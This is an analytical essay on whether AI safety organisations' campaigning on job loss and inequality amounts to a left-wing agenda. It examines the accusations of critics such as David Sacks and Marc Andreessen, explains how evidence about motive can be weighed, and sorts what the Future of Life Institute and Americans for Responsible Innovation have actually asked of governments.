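# Is AI Safety Advocacy on Unemployment and Inequality a Left-Wing Agenda?

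## The organisations, the policies and the question

AI safety organisations say their main purpose is to reduce severe or catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence. For years most of them worked on one danger, that people would build systems more capable than themselves and lose control of them. Some now also campaign on unemployment and concentrated wealth. Critics on the American technology right, including David Sacks, an investor who served as President Trump's AI and crypto czar, say the talk of catastrophe is cover for redistribution, worker protection and bigger government. Others answer that mass unemployment and extreme concentrations of wealth are dangers in themselves or could lead to catastrophe, and that people in both American parties worry about them.

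### Safety groups and ethics groups

The field began among technology enthusiasts. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* traces it to a mid-1990s mailing list on which a teenage Eliezer Yudkowsky became a prominent voice. Yudkowsky at first wanted superhuman AI as soon as possible. He later failed to find a design for a benevolent system that satisfied him, and now wants development to stop. Much of the field's money came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources. Its largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), draws mainly on the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Justen reports that it has put more than $530 million into work on AI risk since 2016, and discloses that his own employer takes money from it.

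After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, well-known computer scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio joined the AI safety movement, and its concerns widened. Justen names job loss and AI-enabled concentration of power as major concerns of the enlarged movement, and the accusation of a left-wing agenda is about this wider focus.

Outsiders often confuse these organisations with AI ethics groups, which study bias, privacy, misinformation and other harms of systems already in use. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, calls the difference mostly one of emphasis, but the two communities seldom work together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, sorted 6,442 papers from twelve conferences by their vocabulary and mapped their co-authorship. Among authors with at least two papers,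 83.1% of collaborations were within one community, and 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two. The communities are probably less separate than those figures suggest, since just over half of these authors had used keywords from both fields.

Safety researchers tend to trace AI failures to systems that pursue the wrong objective, while ethicists tend to trace them to social institutions whose inequities the systems copy and spread. Ethics work draws partly on critical theory, and Justen says the ethics camp has merged into a broader left-leaning coalition hostile to AI in its present form. Ethicists regularly complained that the safety camp's talk of extinction distracts from harm to people now, especially to marginalised groups. Häggström, who places himself on the safety side, found that calls for the other camp to step back came overwhelmingly from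 ethicists.

This history is evidence against the simplest version of the accusation. Inequality was the ethics camp's subject, and critics on the left faulted AI safety for neglecting it. A critic who treats both communities as "AI safety" will find plenty of left-wing material but may attribute it to the wrong people. The history does not establish what safety groups have done since they took up jobs and wealth themselves. The camps also don't match party lines neatly. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) notes that both the left and the right include people who take uncontrollable AI seriously and people who dismiss it.

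### Six factions

*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to American AI politics updated just after the November midterms, divides the field more finely, into six factions. The table gives Gage's scheme, with some names and concerns from Justen.

| Faction | Position and people |
|---|---|
| Tech Right | AI brings abundance; regulation protects established firms and helps China. Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg Brockman |
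| AI Safety | Advanced AI could be catastrophic, so the leading laboratories need binding rules now. Coefficient Giving; money from Anthropic and its staff |
| AI Ethics | AI already harms people through bias and discrimination. Timnit Gebru, the AI Now Institute |
| AI Populists | The trouble is who controls AI, and the technology itself is secondary. Tech workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors |
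| MAGA Populists | Big technology companies threaten jobs, children, family and religious values. Steve Bannon, Marjorie Taylor Greene |
| Pragmatists | They shape the wording of bills and stay out of campaigns |

The AI Populists are the faction most relevant to the accusation. Their theory of change, as Gage describes it in *AI Factions*, an earlier edition of the guide, treats near-term harms such as job loss as both legitimate concerns and "organizing gateways" to demands about power and wealth. Critics allege something similar of safety organisations, but Gage attributes this approach to a different faction, and she does not call even that faction's concern about jobs insincere. The two factions are easy to conflate. For example, the campaign-finance tracker she relies on puts both under "pro-safety" in its account of the $72.3 million that AI-focused political committees spent on the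 2026 elections.

Gage directs the Higher Ground Institute, which describes its work as helping progressive organisations adopt new technology. Higher Ground Labs' *Beyond Better Tools* says the institute was founded to be a hub for innovation "across the Democratic and progressive space". Her position probably makes her well informed about how progressive campaigners think but less neutral about the Tech Right. Justen's map, drawn from closer to the safety camp, matches hers on the Tech Right, the MAGA base, safety and ethics, but has no separate populist faction. The line between safety groups and AI Populists therefore needs to be checked for each group.

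Labour organisations do not fit into a single faction, because their first duty is to their members, whose interests differ. Gage reports that building trades unions want the construction jobs that data centres bring, while the American Federation of Teachers helps fund a group that wants to make it politically damaging to accept AI-industry money. Actors and screenwriters are fighting separately over consent and pay for training data.

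The AI companies are distinct from the safety groups, though Anthropic is harder to separate from them. Seven senior OpenAI staff founded it in 2021, reportedly because they did not trust OpenAI's leadership to take safety seriously enough, and its money now supports the safety faction's campaigns. But it also builds and sells AI systems, so its demands are weak evidence of what independent safety groups want, and some of those groups consider the company hypocritical.

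### Existential and catastrophic risk

Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, gave the standard definition of existential risk as a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. He sorts these outcomes into four classes: humanity might die out, stagnate permanently, reach full technological power in an irreparably bad form, or reach it in a good form and later ruin its prospects. Only the first requires everyone to die, so a permanently bad social order could in principle count as an existential catastrophe.

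Bostrom's arithmetic shows why believers give this category such priority. If a billion people can live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, there is room for about 10<sup>16</sup> lives of normal length. Cutting the risk of losing them by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10<sup>-8</sup>, then saves 100 million lives in expectation. Anyone who reasons this way has little reason to work on retraining laid-off workers for its own sake, and critics can fairly ask why a movement with these premises talks about jobs at all.

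One possible answer is that social harms add to existential risk. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, in which a single event ends or cripples humanity, from an accumulative one, in which smaller social harms build up until they pass a critical threshold. Unemployment is mostly irrelevant to the first kind, but it may help cause the second if the causal steps hold.

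Catastrophic risk is the wider category and covers harm on a very large scale, whether or not humanity recovers, but definitions vary. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives as examples several million deaths or severe disruption of the social and political order, and unemployment on a large enough scale might count as the latter. The definition in California's law on frontier AI is much narrower and does not cover layoffs across an economy. According to the copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a single incident must cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, an AI system must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control.

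Other specialists treat lost jobs as a risk of AI without calling them a catastrophe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists labour market impacts under "systemic risks", separately from malicious use and malfunctions. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel, so the worry is hardly confined to the American left. But the report makes no specific policy recommendations, and people who agree that AI may destroy jobs can still disagree about what a government should do.

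### The policies at issue

A social-policy demand is a call for government action on jobs, income, wealth or working conditions. Five such demands recur in the dispute, and they differ greatly in how much government action they involve.

Job-loss reporting rules require employers to tell the government when AI changes their headcount. The main American example is the bill that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced in November 2025. According to the Office of Sen. Warner (2025), major companies and federal agencies would report layoffs and other AI-related job effects every quarter to the Department of Labor, which would publish the results. The bill is meant to provide information and would not pay people who lose their jobs.

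Retraining means public support for displaced workers while they learn other work. It assumes that other work will be available, an assumption that becomes weaker the faster AI spreads across occupations. A basic income does not depend on that assumption. The state pays everyone a regular sum in cash, whether or not they need it or are looking for a job, but this costs the treasury far more than retraining.

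Taxes on AI use would charge companies for the work their systems do. Campaigners often speak of a "token tax", named after the units of text that language models process and that developers use to bill customers. Such a tax could raise money for displaced workers or slow further displacement by making AI more expensive. These aims conflict, because a rate high enough to deter use raises less money. Gage reports another aim among AI Populists, which is to put enough pressure on the laboratories to make them negotiate.

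With a public ownership stake, a government or public fund holds shares in AI companies, and citizens receive part of the profits as owners. If the shares carry votes, the state also gains a say in how the companies are run.

### Four meanings of "left-wing"

People who call these demands left-wing may be talking about a policy's content, its supporters, the motive behind it, or how the public sees it. These are separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

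Judging a policy by its content means asking how far it moves income from owners to workers, or decisions from markets to the state. By that measure, a large basic income or a controlling public stake is well to the left, while a reporting rule is barely left-wing. The measure is rough, because Alaska, which reliably votes Republican for president, has paid its residents a yearly dividend since 1982 from a public fund built on oil revenue.

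A measure's content may not predict which political camp its backers come from, as Hawley's name on the reporting bill suggests. People can also disagree about who speaks for a camp. According to Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026), a group called Humans First says it represents the MAGA base, while people familiar with the administration say it has no influence in the White House.

Motive is the hardest of the four to establish, and the word "agenda" is mostly a claim about motive. A pretext is a stated reason that is not the real one, so a group using one would keep making the same demand if the stated reason no longer applied. If someone proved that AI posed no danger of catastrophe, a group using catastrophe as a pretext would still ask for the same taxes. But a group that sincerely feared mass unemployment might do so too, provided it had given unemployment as a separate reason.

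A policy is left-coded when people see it as belonging to the left, whatever its origin or content. Vocabulary alone may be enough to create that impression. Gage notes that safety groups use "accountability" to mean tests of AI models, while AI Populists use it to mean antitrust cases and subpoenas. A voter who hears the word cannot tell which meaning the speaker intends.

A partisan agenda is a programme that somebody chose because it serves a party or camp, so one party's support for a policy is not enough to make it partisan. Parties take positions for reasons that have little to do with the groups that first proposed them. Leicht argues in *AI & Jobs* that Democrats can attack AI companies on jobs at little political risk, since they can accuse Republicans of selling out workers to big technology firms, whereas a Republican turn against AI would endanger the alliance between the tech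 right and the MAGA base. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* describes conservative sceptics of AI whose proposals are vague on labour, a subject that makes Republicans uncomfortable. For these reasons alone, a jobs measure could end up with mostly Democratic votes even if the group that proposed it had courted both parties equally. The case for calling a group's agenda partisan is stronger when the group passes over a measure that would achieve the same aim and that the other party would accept.

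### Weighing the evidence

Much of the evidence in this dispute fits both sides' accounts. The likelihood ratio measures how much a piece of evidence should count for or against a claim. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

Suppose you wonder on a Saturday whether your neighbour has gone away for the week, and you start with odds of 1 to 4 that he has (a 20% chance). His car is missing, which would be 90% likely if he were away and 45% likely if he were not, since he could be out shopping. The ratio of those two likelihoods is 2. Three days of newspapers on his doorstep would be perhaps 60% likely if he were away and 3% likely if he were not, a ratio of 20. To update your belief, you multiply your starting odds by the ratio. The missing car alone raises the odds to 1 to 2, or about 33%, and the newspapers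 alone would raise them to 5 to 1, or about 83%. Evidence with a ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged, however striking it looked.

A safety organisation's support for retraining is, by itself, weak evidence of its motive. A group using catastrophe as cover for a left-wing agenda would support retraining, and so would a group that feared mass unemployment. Actions that one kind of group would take much more often than the other are much stronger evidence.

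The accusation bundles several claims, so the first step is to separate them and state each so that evidence could count against it. The second is to record what the organisations ask for on jobs and inequality, since the accusation fails early if their demands are rare or mild. The next questions are whether unemployment and inequality could plausibly lead to catastrophe, and whether the warnings about them match the economic evidence so far. Party support, donors, staff and election spending bear on whose cause this is. What strategists tell one another bears on motive, and can help to distinguish ordinary coalition-building from pretext. Public reaction comes last, because a sincere and well-argued demand can still lose AI safety the support of half the country.

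## Turning the accusation into claims that can be tested

Marc Andreessen and David Sacks have made the best-known versions of the accusation. Andreessen mainly attacks the idea that AI will destroy jobs and concentrate wealth, while Sacks mainly attacks the people who spread it.

### Andreessen and the charge of Marxism

Andreessen co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies and hosts his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* on its website. Guzman (2023) reported on the essay in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world’* the day it came out, 6 June 2023. Andreessen goes through five fears about AI: that it will kill everyone, ruin society with harmful output, take all the jobs, cause crippling inequality, or help bad people do bad things. He accepts only the last, saying AI will help criminals and hostile governments,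 and he thinks the greatest danger is that China will dominate the technology.

He argues that people who expect mass unemployment commit the "lump of labour" fallacy, the belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work. When machines make production cheaper, prices fall, customers spend what they save on other things, and new industries hire the displaced workers. Wages also rise, because workers with better tools produce more and employers compete for productive workers.

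He then addresses the fear that if AI does take the jobs, its owners will take all the money. He calls this fear "a central claim of Marxism" and considers it long refuted. He argues that owners make the most profit by selling to as many customers as possible, so competition pushes prices down until nearly everyone has the product and customers capture most of the value. His example is Tesla, which started with an expensive sports car and used the proceeds to build cheaper models. He blames today's inequality on housing, education and health care, where he says government intervention keeps new technology out.

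The reference to Marx does not settle anything, because Marxists can be right about a particular market and many people worry about concentrated wealth without having got the idea from Marx. The economic argument is more serious but incomplete. Cheap products help people who have money to spend, and most people get their money from wages. Andreessen answers that if AI replaced all existing labour, prices would fall almost to zero and entrepreneurs would hire again, and that the cycle would repeat if AI took those jobs too. But the new jobs would have to arrive before people ran out of income, and employers would have to prefer people to machines for at least some of them.

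Andreessen also questions motives. He divides reformers into "Baptists", who sincerely want a reform, and "Bootleggers", who profit from it, as smugglers did from Prohibition. He counts some paid AI safety experts among the Bootleggers. But he describes the wider movement as a cult, and cult members usually believe the doctrine. He does not accuse anyone of using extinction as cover for redistribution. He writes that attacking people's motives is not enough, and that their arguments deserve an answer on the merits.

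### Sacks and the sequence of alarms

Sacks put the accusation in political terms around the end of May 2025, in the All-In Podcast's *AI Doom vs Boom, EA Cult Returns, BBB Upside*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had just warned that unemployment could reach 10 to 20% within a few years. Sacks worked for an administration that was backing a budget bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, and Anthropic opposed the ban. He was therefore a party to an ongoing dispute over regulation, which is a reason to check his claims but not to dismiss them.

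He conceded that loss of control and widespread job loss were "legitimate things to worry about", but said that people were hyping them far beyond the evidence. He put the chance of China winning the AI race at perhaps 30% and thought the existential risk was much lower. He said the public had first heard about bioweapons, then about superintelligence, and "now it's the job loss". He called frightening people a "tried and true tactic" of those who want a more powerful government. He described the organisations raising the alarm as a network of fronts for effective altruism, funded by a "hardcore leftist", Dustin Moskovitz.

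Sacks went further on X. When Barack Obama shared claims about AI job loss, Sacks called this part of an influence operation for global AI governance, "a massive power grab by the bureaucratic state". In mid-2025 he wrote that the left's vision of the AI future was everyone on welfare. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*, reports a post from that August in which Sacks called apocalyptic predictions of job loss "as overhyped as AGI itself". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that matches people at most intellectual work. His main reason was that models needed people to supply context, write prompts and check the output. That argument was about the models of 2025 and gets weaker as models need less supervision.

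In November 2025 Sacks called his target the "Doomer Industrial Complex". Eva Roytburg's Fortune article *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (2025) describes his claim that effective altruist billionaires had used about $1 billion to manufacture Americans' distrust of AI. He took that figure from the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt's map of the funding. As evidence, he cited polling in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. That gap is weak evidence of a campaign, because the two countries differ in many ways besides their exposure to American philanthropy.

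Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people fear cheating, bias and job loss, and that the billionaires talk about something else. If he is right, donors paid to spread fear of extinction, but the public became afraid of other things. Sacks could answer that job loss is the new alarm, but he would then have to show that the same donors paid to spread it.

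The charge continued into 2026. In June, Sacks, by then the former AI czar, said the heads of the leading laboratories kept predicting massive job loss, which was "not a story that I believe" (Asianet Newsable, *Sacks Slams Sanders' AI Plan, Warns of 'CCP-Style Social Credit'*). He was responding to Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for public ownership of AI shares, which he called a "stupidity tax" (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*).

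In September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation set off new demands for regulation. Sacks suggested that somebody had "orchestrated" it, according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026). "I think this is becoming a panic," he told CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. President Trump called attempts to limit AI part of a "sick conspiracy", according to The Irish Times' *Donald Trump says attempts to limit artificial intelligence* (2026).

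Sacks's sequence is wrong as a history of the field. Bostrom was writing about existential risk in 2012, and Andreessen's list of current fears in 2023 already included extinction, job loss and inequality. The sequence fits Anthropic's headlines better, and Sacks did start from those. But Anthropic does not appear to have dropped one warning when it took up the next. A few months after Amodei's warning about jobs, the company backed California's SB 53, a law about AI-assisted weapons and systems that escape control.

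The accusation is harder to dismiss if it doesn't require anyone to be lying. If people who already trust government acquire money and influence, they will find arguments for regulation persuasive and ask for less evidence than they should. When one alarm fades, another will seem urgent to them, and they will again want to give the state more power. If they are wrong, the state may keep that power anyway. Sacks thinks government control of the population through AI is probably the greatest dystopian danger.

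On this account, sincere people could advance a political programme without noticing. But the remedy stays the same only in very general terms. A laid-off accountant gets no help from limits on advanced chips, and a basic income would not stop a bioweapon.

### Five claims

The accusation combines five claims:

1. The demands are left-wing in content.
2. The demands do not follow from the risk.
3. The warnings exaggerate the harms.
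4. The donors and staff are partisan.
5. The risk is a pretext.

Each claim can be true without the others. A sincere group with Republican donors might exaggerate, and partisan donors might pay for accurate research. Only the claim of pretext necessarily accuses anyone of dishonesty. A measure that reduces a real danger at a reasonable cost is worth having even if some of its supporters wanted it all along.

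Testing whether the content of the advocacy is left-wing requires a record of what safety organisations publicly ask for, and how prominently. The critics' case is stronger if several organisations campaign for large transfers, taxes on AI use or public ownership, and weaker if such demands are rare or most of what the organisations ask for is little more than a reporting rule.

Demands from people outside AI safety groups should not count as evidence of what those groups want. For example, Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that executives who predict ruin for so many workers can hardly complain about partial nationalisation. Jacobin is a left-wing magazine and makes this left-wing case openly.

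Sacks's own description of the agenda fits this claim badly. On the podcast he listed regulation of computing hardware, safety and security rules, international agreements, and ethical and social considerations. These mean more government, but only the last, which is vague, could include moving income from owners to workers. He also complained that supporters of limits on chip exports were posing as China hawks to win over the Trump administration. Posing that way would be pointless if only the left could favour such limits.

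One test is whether a group's policy demands address the risk it names. Income support is an obvious response to mass unemployment, but not to an AI-designed virus. The critics' case would be stronger if a group attached social-policy demands to a warning about extinction without explaining the connection, or if it ignored a cheaper measure that reduced the same danger with less government. Their case would be weaker if the group gave a causal argument whose steps outsiders could check.

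Sanders's plan would put half the stock of the major AI companies into a public fund. Even if the executives are right about job losses, the plan's supporters would still have to explain why the share should be half rather than a tenth.

The claim of **exaggeration** can be tested only against forecasts with numbers and dates, and critics have to quote them accurately. Amodei said unemployment could reach 10 to 20%. Sacks attacked a statement that half of white-collar jobs would disappear within two years, and said no one could know this so precisely. A warning that something could happen is not refuted if it doesn't happen, but people who repeatedly give high probabilities to events that don't happen are exaggerating.

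Sacks attributes the forecasts to the heads of AI companies, so they count against safety organisations only where those organisations repeat them. Sceptics' claims need to be testable too. Andreessen complains that believers in killer AI offer no testable hypothesis, yet he writes that technology "doesn’t destroy jobs and never will". A long fall in total employment that neither a recession nor a change in population could explain would be evidence against his claim.

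As evidence of partisanship, Sacks cites Moskovitz's funding of Chesa Boudin, the San Francisco prosecutor whom voters recalled, and the Biden officials who went to work at Anthropic. These facts concern one donor and one company. To show that safety organisations are partisan, critics would need evidence that money or jobs depended on helping one party, or that groups changed position when it suited that party. Counting Democrats is not enough, because nonprofit staff in Washington and San Francisco would probably lean Democratic anyway. Grants to conservative groups, and campaigns against Democrats who oppose safety rules, would count against the claim.

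Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, told Roytburg that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work". A partisan funder would probably say the same, so the statement is weak evidence against partisanship.

Some critics describe a coalition that is not especially left-wing. Nonzero's *AI and the New McCarthyism* quotes the New York Post columnist Lydia Moynihan, who claimed that fear of AI had brought together socialists, Hollywood unions, Chinese officials and organisers of the events of 6 January, when Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol. Such an alliance, if it exists, is hard to describe as one party's programme.

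The best evidence that a group's stated concern is a pretext would be that it kept making the same demand after its reason no longer held. If good data showed that AI was creating more jobs than it destroyed, a group that dropped its call for a tax on AI use would look sincere, but one that found a new reason for the same tax would not. Private documents could also help if they showed that staff chose which danger to warn about because it polled well, not because they believed in it. Groups that support measures the left dislikes, or that accept a market solution to the same problem, are less likely to be using a pretext.

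Sacks has given some evidence against this claim. When a co-host asked whether the people warning about existential risk believed in it only when they were raising money, Sacks replied, according to an automatic transcript, "I think they believe it all the time". He was talking about superintelligence, so he could still argue that the concern about jobs is insincere, but he would need separate evidence for that.

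### "Woke AI" and regulatory capture

Critics often combine the accusation with a complaint about "woke AI", meaning that developers build progressive opinions into their models' answers. On the podcast, Sacks cited a Google system that depicted George Washington as black. Andreessen had warned in 2023 that "thought police" would try to control what AI may say. Dossier's *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is About Thought Control, Not Runaway Superintelligence* is probably the fullest version of the complaint. It accuses Anthropic of presenting censorship as safety and describes the runaway-AI scenario as largely a distraction.

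Researchers can test this complaint by giving models matched questions from the left and the right and comparing the answers. The results would not be evidence of a company's position on jobs or inequality. A company could train a model with a strong progressive slant and still oppose every tax on AI use, or train a neutral model and support a basic income.

Trump's 2026 remarks about Anthropic illustrate the confusion. On 27 February he called it a "radical left" and "woke" company, as Combs reports in *Pentagon declares Anthropic AI 'supply chain risk to national security'* (2026). He also ordered federal agencies that day to stop using its products. WYSU's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems* (2026) attributes the ban to a dispute with the Pentagon over whether Anthropic could forbid using its tools for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons.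 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also moved to label the company a supply chain risk, which could stop military suppliers from working with it, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026).

By June, Trump was saying that Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump says he no longer views Anthropic as a national security threat*). Neither the insult nor the compliment was about redistribution. "Radical left" seems to have meant here that the company was defying the government, which is an odd charge to combine with the complaint that it wants stronger government.

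Another complaint is regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves, usually by making business harder for smaller competitors. Andreessen cites the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed after the financial crisis to deal with banks that were too big to fail. He says it left those banks much larger. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He also blamed the company for a frenzy of state laws that he said was damaging startups.

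The immediate issue was SB 53, which requires transparency from AI developers and protects whistleblowers. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly. Its co-founder Jack Clark answered that the company would have preferred a federal standard but backed California's law because Congress had not acted. He also argued for simple rules with thresholds that protect startups. Those thresholds should be checked, because a rule that exempts small developers is a poor way to suppress them. A large company may still gain from such a rule if it already does what the law requires and its main rivals do not.

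Evidence of regulatory capture is often evidence against a left-wing agenda, because a company that wants regulation for profit has no reason to want a heavy tax on its own services or a public fund that takes half its shares. Both complaints could still be true of different people. One of the podcast's hosts suggested this, describing idealists, profit-seekers and politicians who use one another. Critics who believe this should say which people they mean, because little can be inferred about a company's business strategy from a donor's politics.

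### The opposite accusation from the left

While Sacks was accusing safety groups of serving the left, critics on the left were accusing them of drawing attention away from the left's concerns. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, by Angela Müller and Spielkamp, presents the position of AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates the harms of automated systems. They say they take long-term risks seriously, but they share the ethicists' complaint about distraction and say that money is misdirected too. The neglected problems they list include the conditions of the workers who train AI and the power of companies over the communities they affect.

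Müller and Spielkamp argue partly against calculations like Bostrom's, in which a small chance of saving future lives outweighs any programme for today's workers. They object that the probabilities are personal guesses with no track record behind them, and that human dignity and rights do not belong in the calculation at all. They also suspect that the method overlooks dangers with complicated causes. For example, a society that violates rights may lose its democracy, then its ability to cooperate, and then its ability to deal with any existential threat.

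They add that this focus suits AI companies, because profits are safe if AI stays under control and won't matter if it kills everyone. This is less convincing, because safety groups also ask for binding rules that would cost companies money now. Such rules evidently don't suit the whole industry, since Anthropic was the only major company to publicly support SB 53.

The critics on the two sides disagree about the politics of the same funder. Sacks described Open Philanthropy's backers as "Trump haters". Müller and Spielkamp call Open Philanthropy an influential organisation in a movement whose ideas, they say, fit well with Silicon Valley and the politics of the current US administration.

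None of this proves that safety groups are neutral. A biased group can still draw criticism from people who share its bias, and two opposed critics can both be wrong. Left-wing movements also often quarrel with one another, so attacks from the left should perhaps only halve the odds that the left created AI safety as a vehicle for its agenda.

The left's lack of interest in AI supports the same conclusion. *The left is missing out on AI* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) argued in February that the left as a movement had mostly mocked or ignored advanced AI, and quoted an OpenAI manager who thought the left had "completely abdicated" its role in the debate about humanity's long-term future. A movement that had built AI safety for its own purposes would presumably have paid more attention to it. But this is evidence only about how AI safety began. The left could still have adopted the cause later, and Sanders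 proposed his public fund only a few months after the article.

The charge that talk of extinction distracts from jobs and inequality also conflicts on a point of fact with the charge of a left-wing agenda. If a group's talk of extinction draws attention away from those issues, the group is not also using it to promote them, unless it tells different audiences different things. Survey experiments can test whether talk of extinction has this effect.

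Both sets of critics could have honest grounds for complaint if they are describing different people or different years. They may mean different people because critics on the right often count ethics researchers as part of AI safety. The timing could also explain it, since a group that ignored inequality in 2023 would have disappointed the left, then alarmed the right when it campaigned on the issue in 2026. Finding out which explanation is right requires knowing what each organisation asked for and when.

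## Sorting what organisations ask for on jobs and inequality

An organisation can warn about job losses without asking the government to do anything about them. It helps to sort each mention of jobs in its publications as a warning or a demand, because a critic who just searches for the word "jobs" will count warnings as demands, and a defender who reads only the demands will miss how often the writers use unemployment to alarm people.

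### How to code a document

For each mention of jobs, income or wealth, the reader records three things:

- whether the writers name a harm or demand a policy
- what kind of policy they demand, if any
- how much of the document the mention fills

Most demands are of five kinds: measurement, retraining, worker protection, redistribution and public ownership. Measurement includes job-loss reporting rules like those in the Hawley-Warner bill. Worker protection means rules on how employers treat their staff, such as limits on surveillance. Redistribution covers a basic income and any tax on AI use that pays for transfers. Each document's author and intended reader also matter, because groups ask different things of different governments.

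The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that has worked on large-scale technological risks since 2014, published a document that is useful for practising this sorting. *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (Van Beek, 2025) was its March 2025 response to the Trump administration's call for ideas for a national AI plan. One of the six sections is headed "Protect American workers from job loss and replacement", but its content is milder than the heading suggests. Van Beek first describes a harm, warning that artificial general intelligence would replace whole categories of job. He then makes a demand for measurement, asking the Secretary of Labor to monitor AI's effect on employment and to report, state by state, which sectors are most at risk.

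Two of Van Beek's phrases are harder to code. He wants the benefits of AI "distributed equitably" but proposes no policy to achieve this. He also asks for a plan to "track and mitigate" the effect on employment, but he describes only the tracking, and mitigation could mean anything from evening classes to a basic income. A cautious coder would record the second request as measurement and note that "mitigate" is undefined.

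The share of the document devoted to workers depends on what is counted. Van Beek's section on workers accounts for one of six sections (17%), or one of eleven recommendations (9%). It runs to about 220 words, less than a tenth of the text, and takes up only part of one page in the paginated version. Counting sections makes the subject look more important. Counting recommendations is fairer when a document contains them, because it compares one request with another.

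### The two statements of 2023

FLI had become widely known two years earlier with *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that called on laboratories to stop training the most powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk, according to Dawn. The letter has four consecutive questions, the second of which is whether we should "automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones". The other three concern propaganda, nonhuman minds that might replace us, and loss of control over civilisation.

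The question names a harm. Its last few words suggest a worry about the meaning of work as well as the pay, and a basic income would not address the loss of meaning. The main demand, a pause, applied to all four questions. But the signatories also listed seven things that a system of AI governance should include at minimum, and the seventh was well-funded institutions to cope with the economic and political disruption that AI would cause. An unemployment office would meet this demand, and perhaps a better election commission would too. The demand touches on the economy but fits none of the five kinds.

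The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, published its one-sentence statement two months later. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) gives the full 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it. The statement does not mention jobs or inequality.

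The organisers attached no policy to the sentence, although it was the most prominent opportunity they ever had to use extinction as cover for redistribution. This is only weak evidence that they had no such aim. They kept the sentence short so that people who disagreed about everything else could sign it, and adding any policy would have lost signatures.

### What two groups asked of the Trump administration

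Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group in Washington, answered the administration's request on the same day as FLI. Two of its 26 recommendations concern jobs (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025). ARI wanted the Department of Labor to put more money into vocational training, especially for work that is hard to automate or that AI creates. It suggested designing new programmes with private companies, modelled on an apprenticeship scheme that Toyota started. It also wanted the government to train its own employees in AI.

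ARI's warning was mild too. It expected "many millions of jobs" to be both created and destroyed, and cited a World Economic Forum forecast that by 2030 AI would create about 170 million jobs and displace 92 million, a net gain of 78 million. Its request therefore did not assume mass unemployment. The submission does not propose a basic income, a tax on AI use or a public stake. ARI also asked for less government in two of its recommendations, which call for faster permits for data centres, chip factories and power lines.

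FLI's submission is less left-wing than its section on workers suggests. Van Beek asked for a moratorium on systems that might escape human control, compulsory off-switches, export controls on the most dangerous models, and enforcement of antitrust law. He also asked for AI "free from ideological agendas" and for the White House to consult its Faith Office and religious communities about AI policy. Before joining FLI, he spent 20 years advising John Thune, the Republican who now leads the Senate.

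Still, both groups were writing to a Republican administration that had just ordered "engineered social agendas" removed from AI, and Van Beek borrowed the order's language. A group with left-wing aims would have hidden them from that administration. The submissions are good evidence of what FLI and ARI thought they could get in March 2025, but weaker evidence of everything they wanted.

In 2026 ARI helped organise a petition asking the House Democrats' commission on AI to oppose preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides the states' own AI laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition petition urges Democratic AI Commission to oppose preemption* quotes the group's president, Brad Carson, as saying that Democratic voters wanted their party to "stand up to the tech industry". He had used no such language with the White House. The tone had moved left, but Republican governors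 also ask for preemption to be opposed.

### Jobs as the warning, something else as the demand

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute launched its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. A context paragraph lists concerns, starting with "human economic obsolescence and disempowerment" and ending with extinction. The statement itself calls only for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it.

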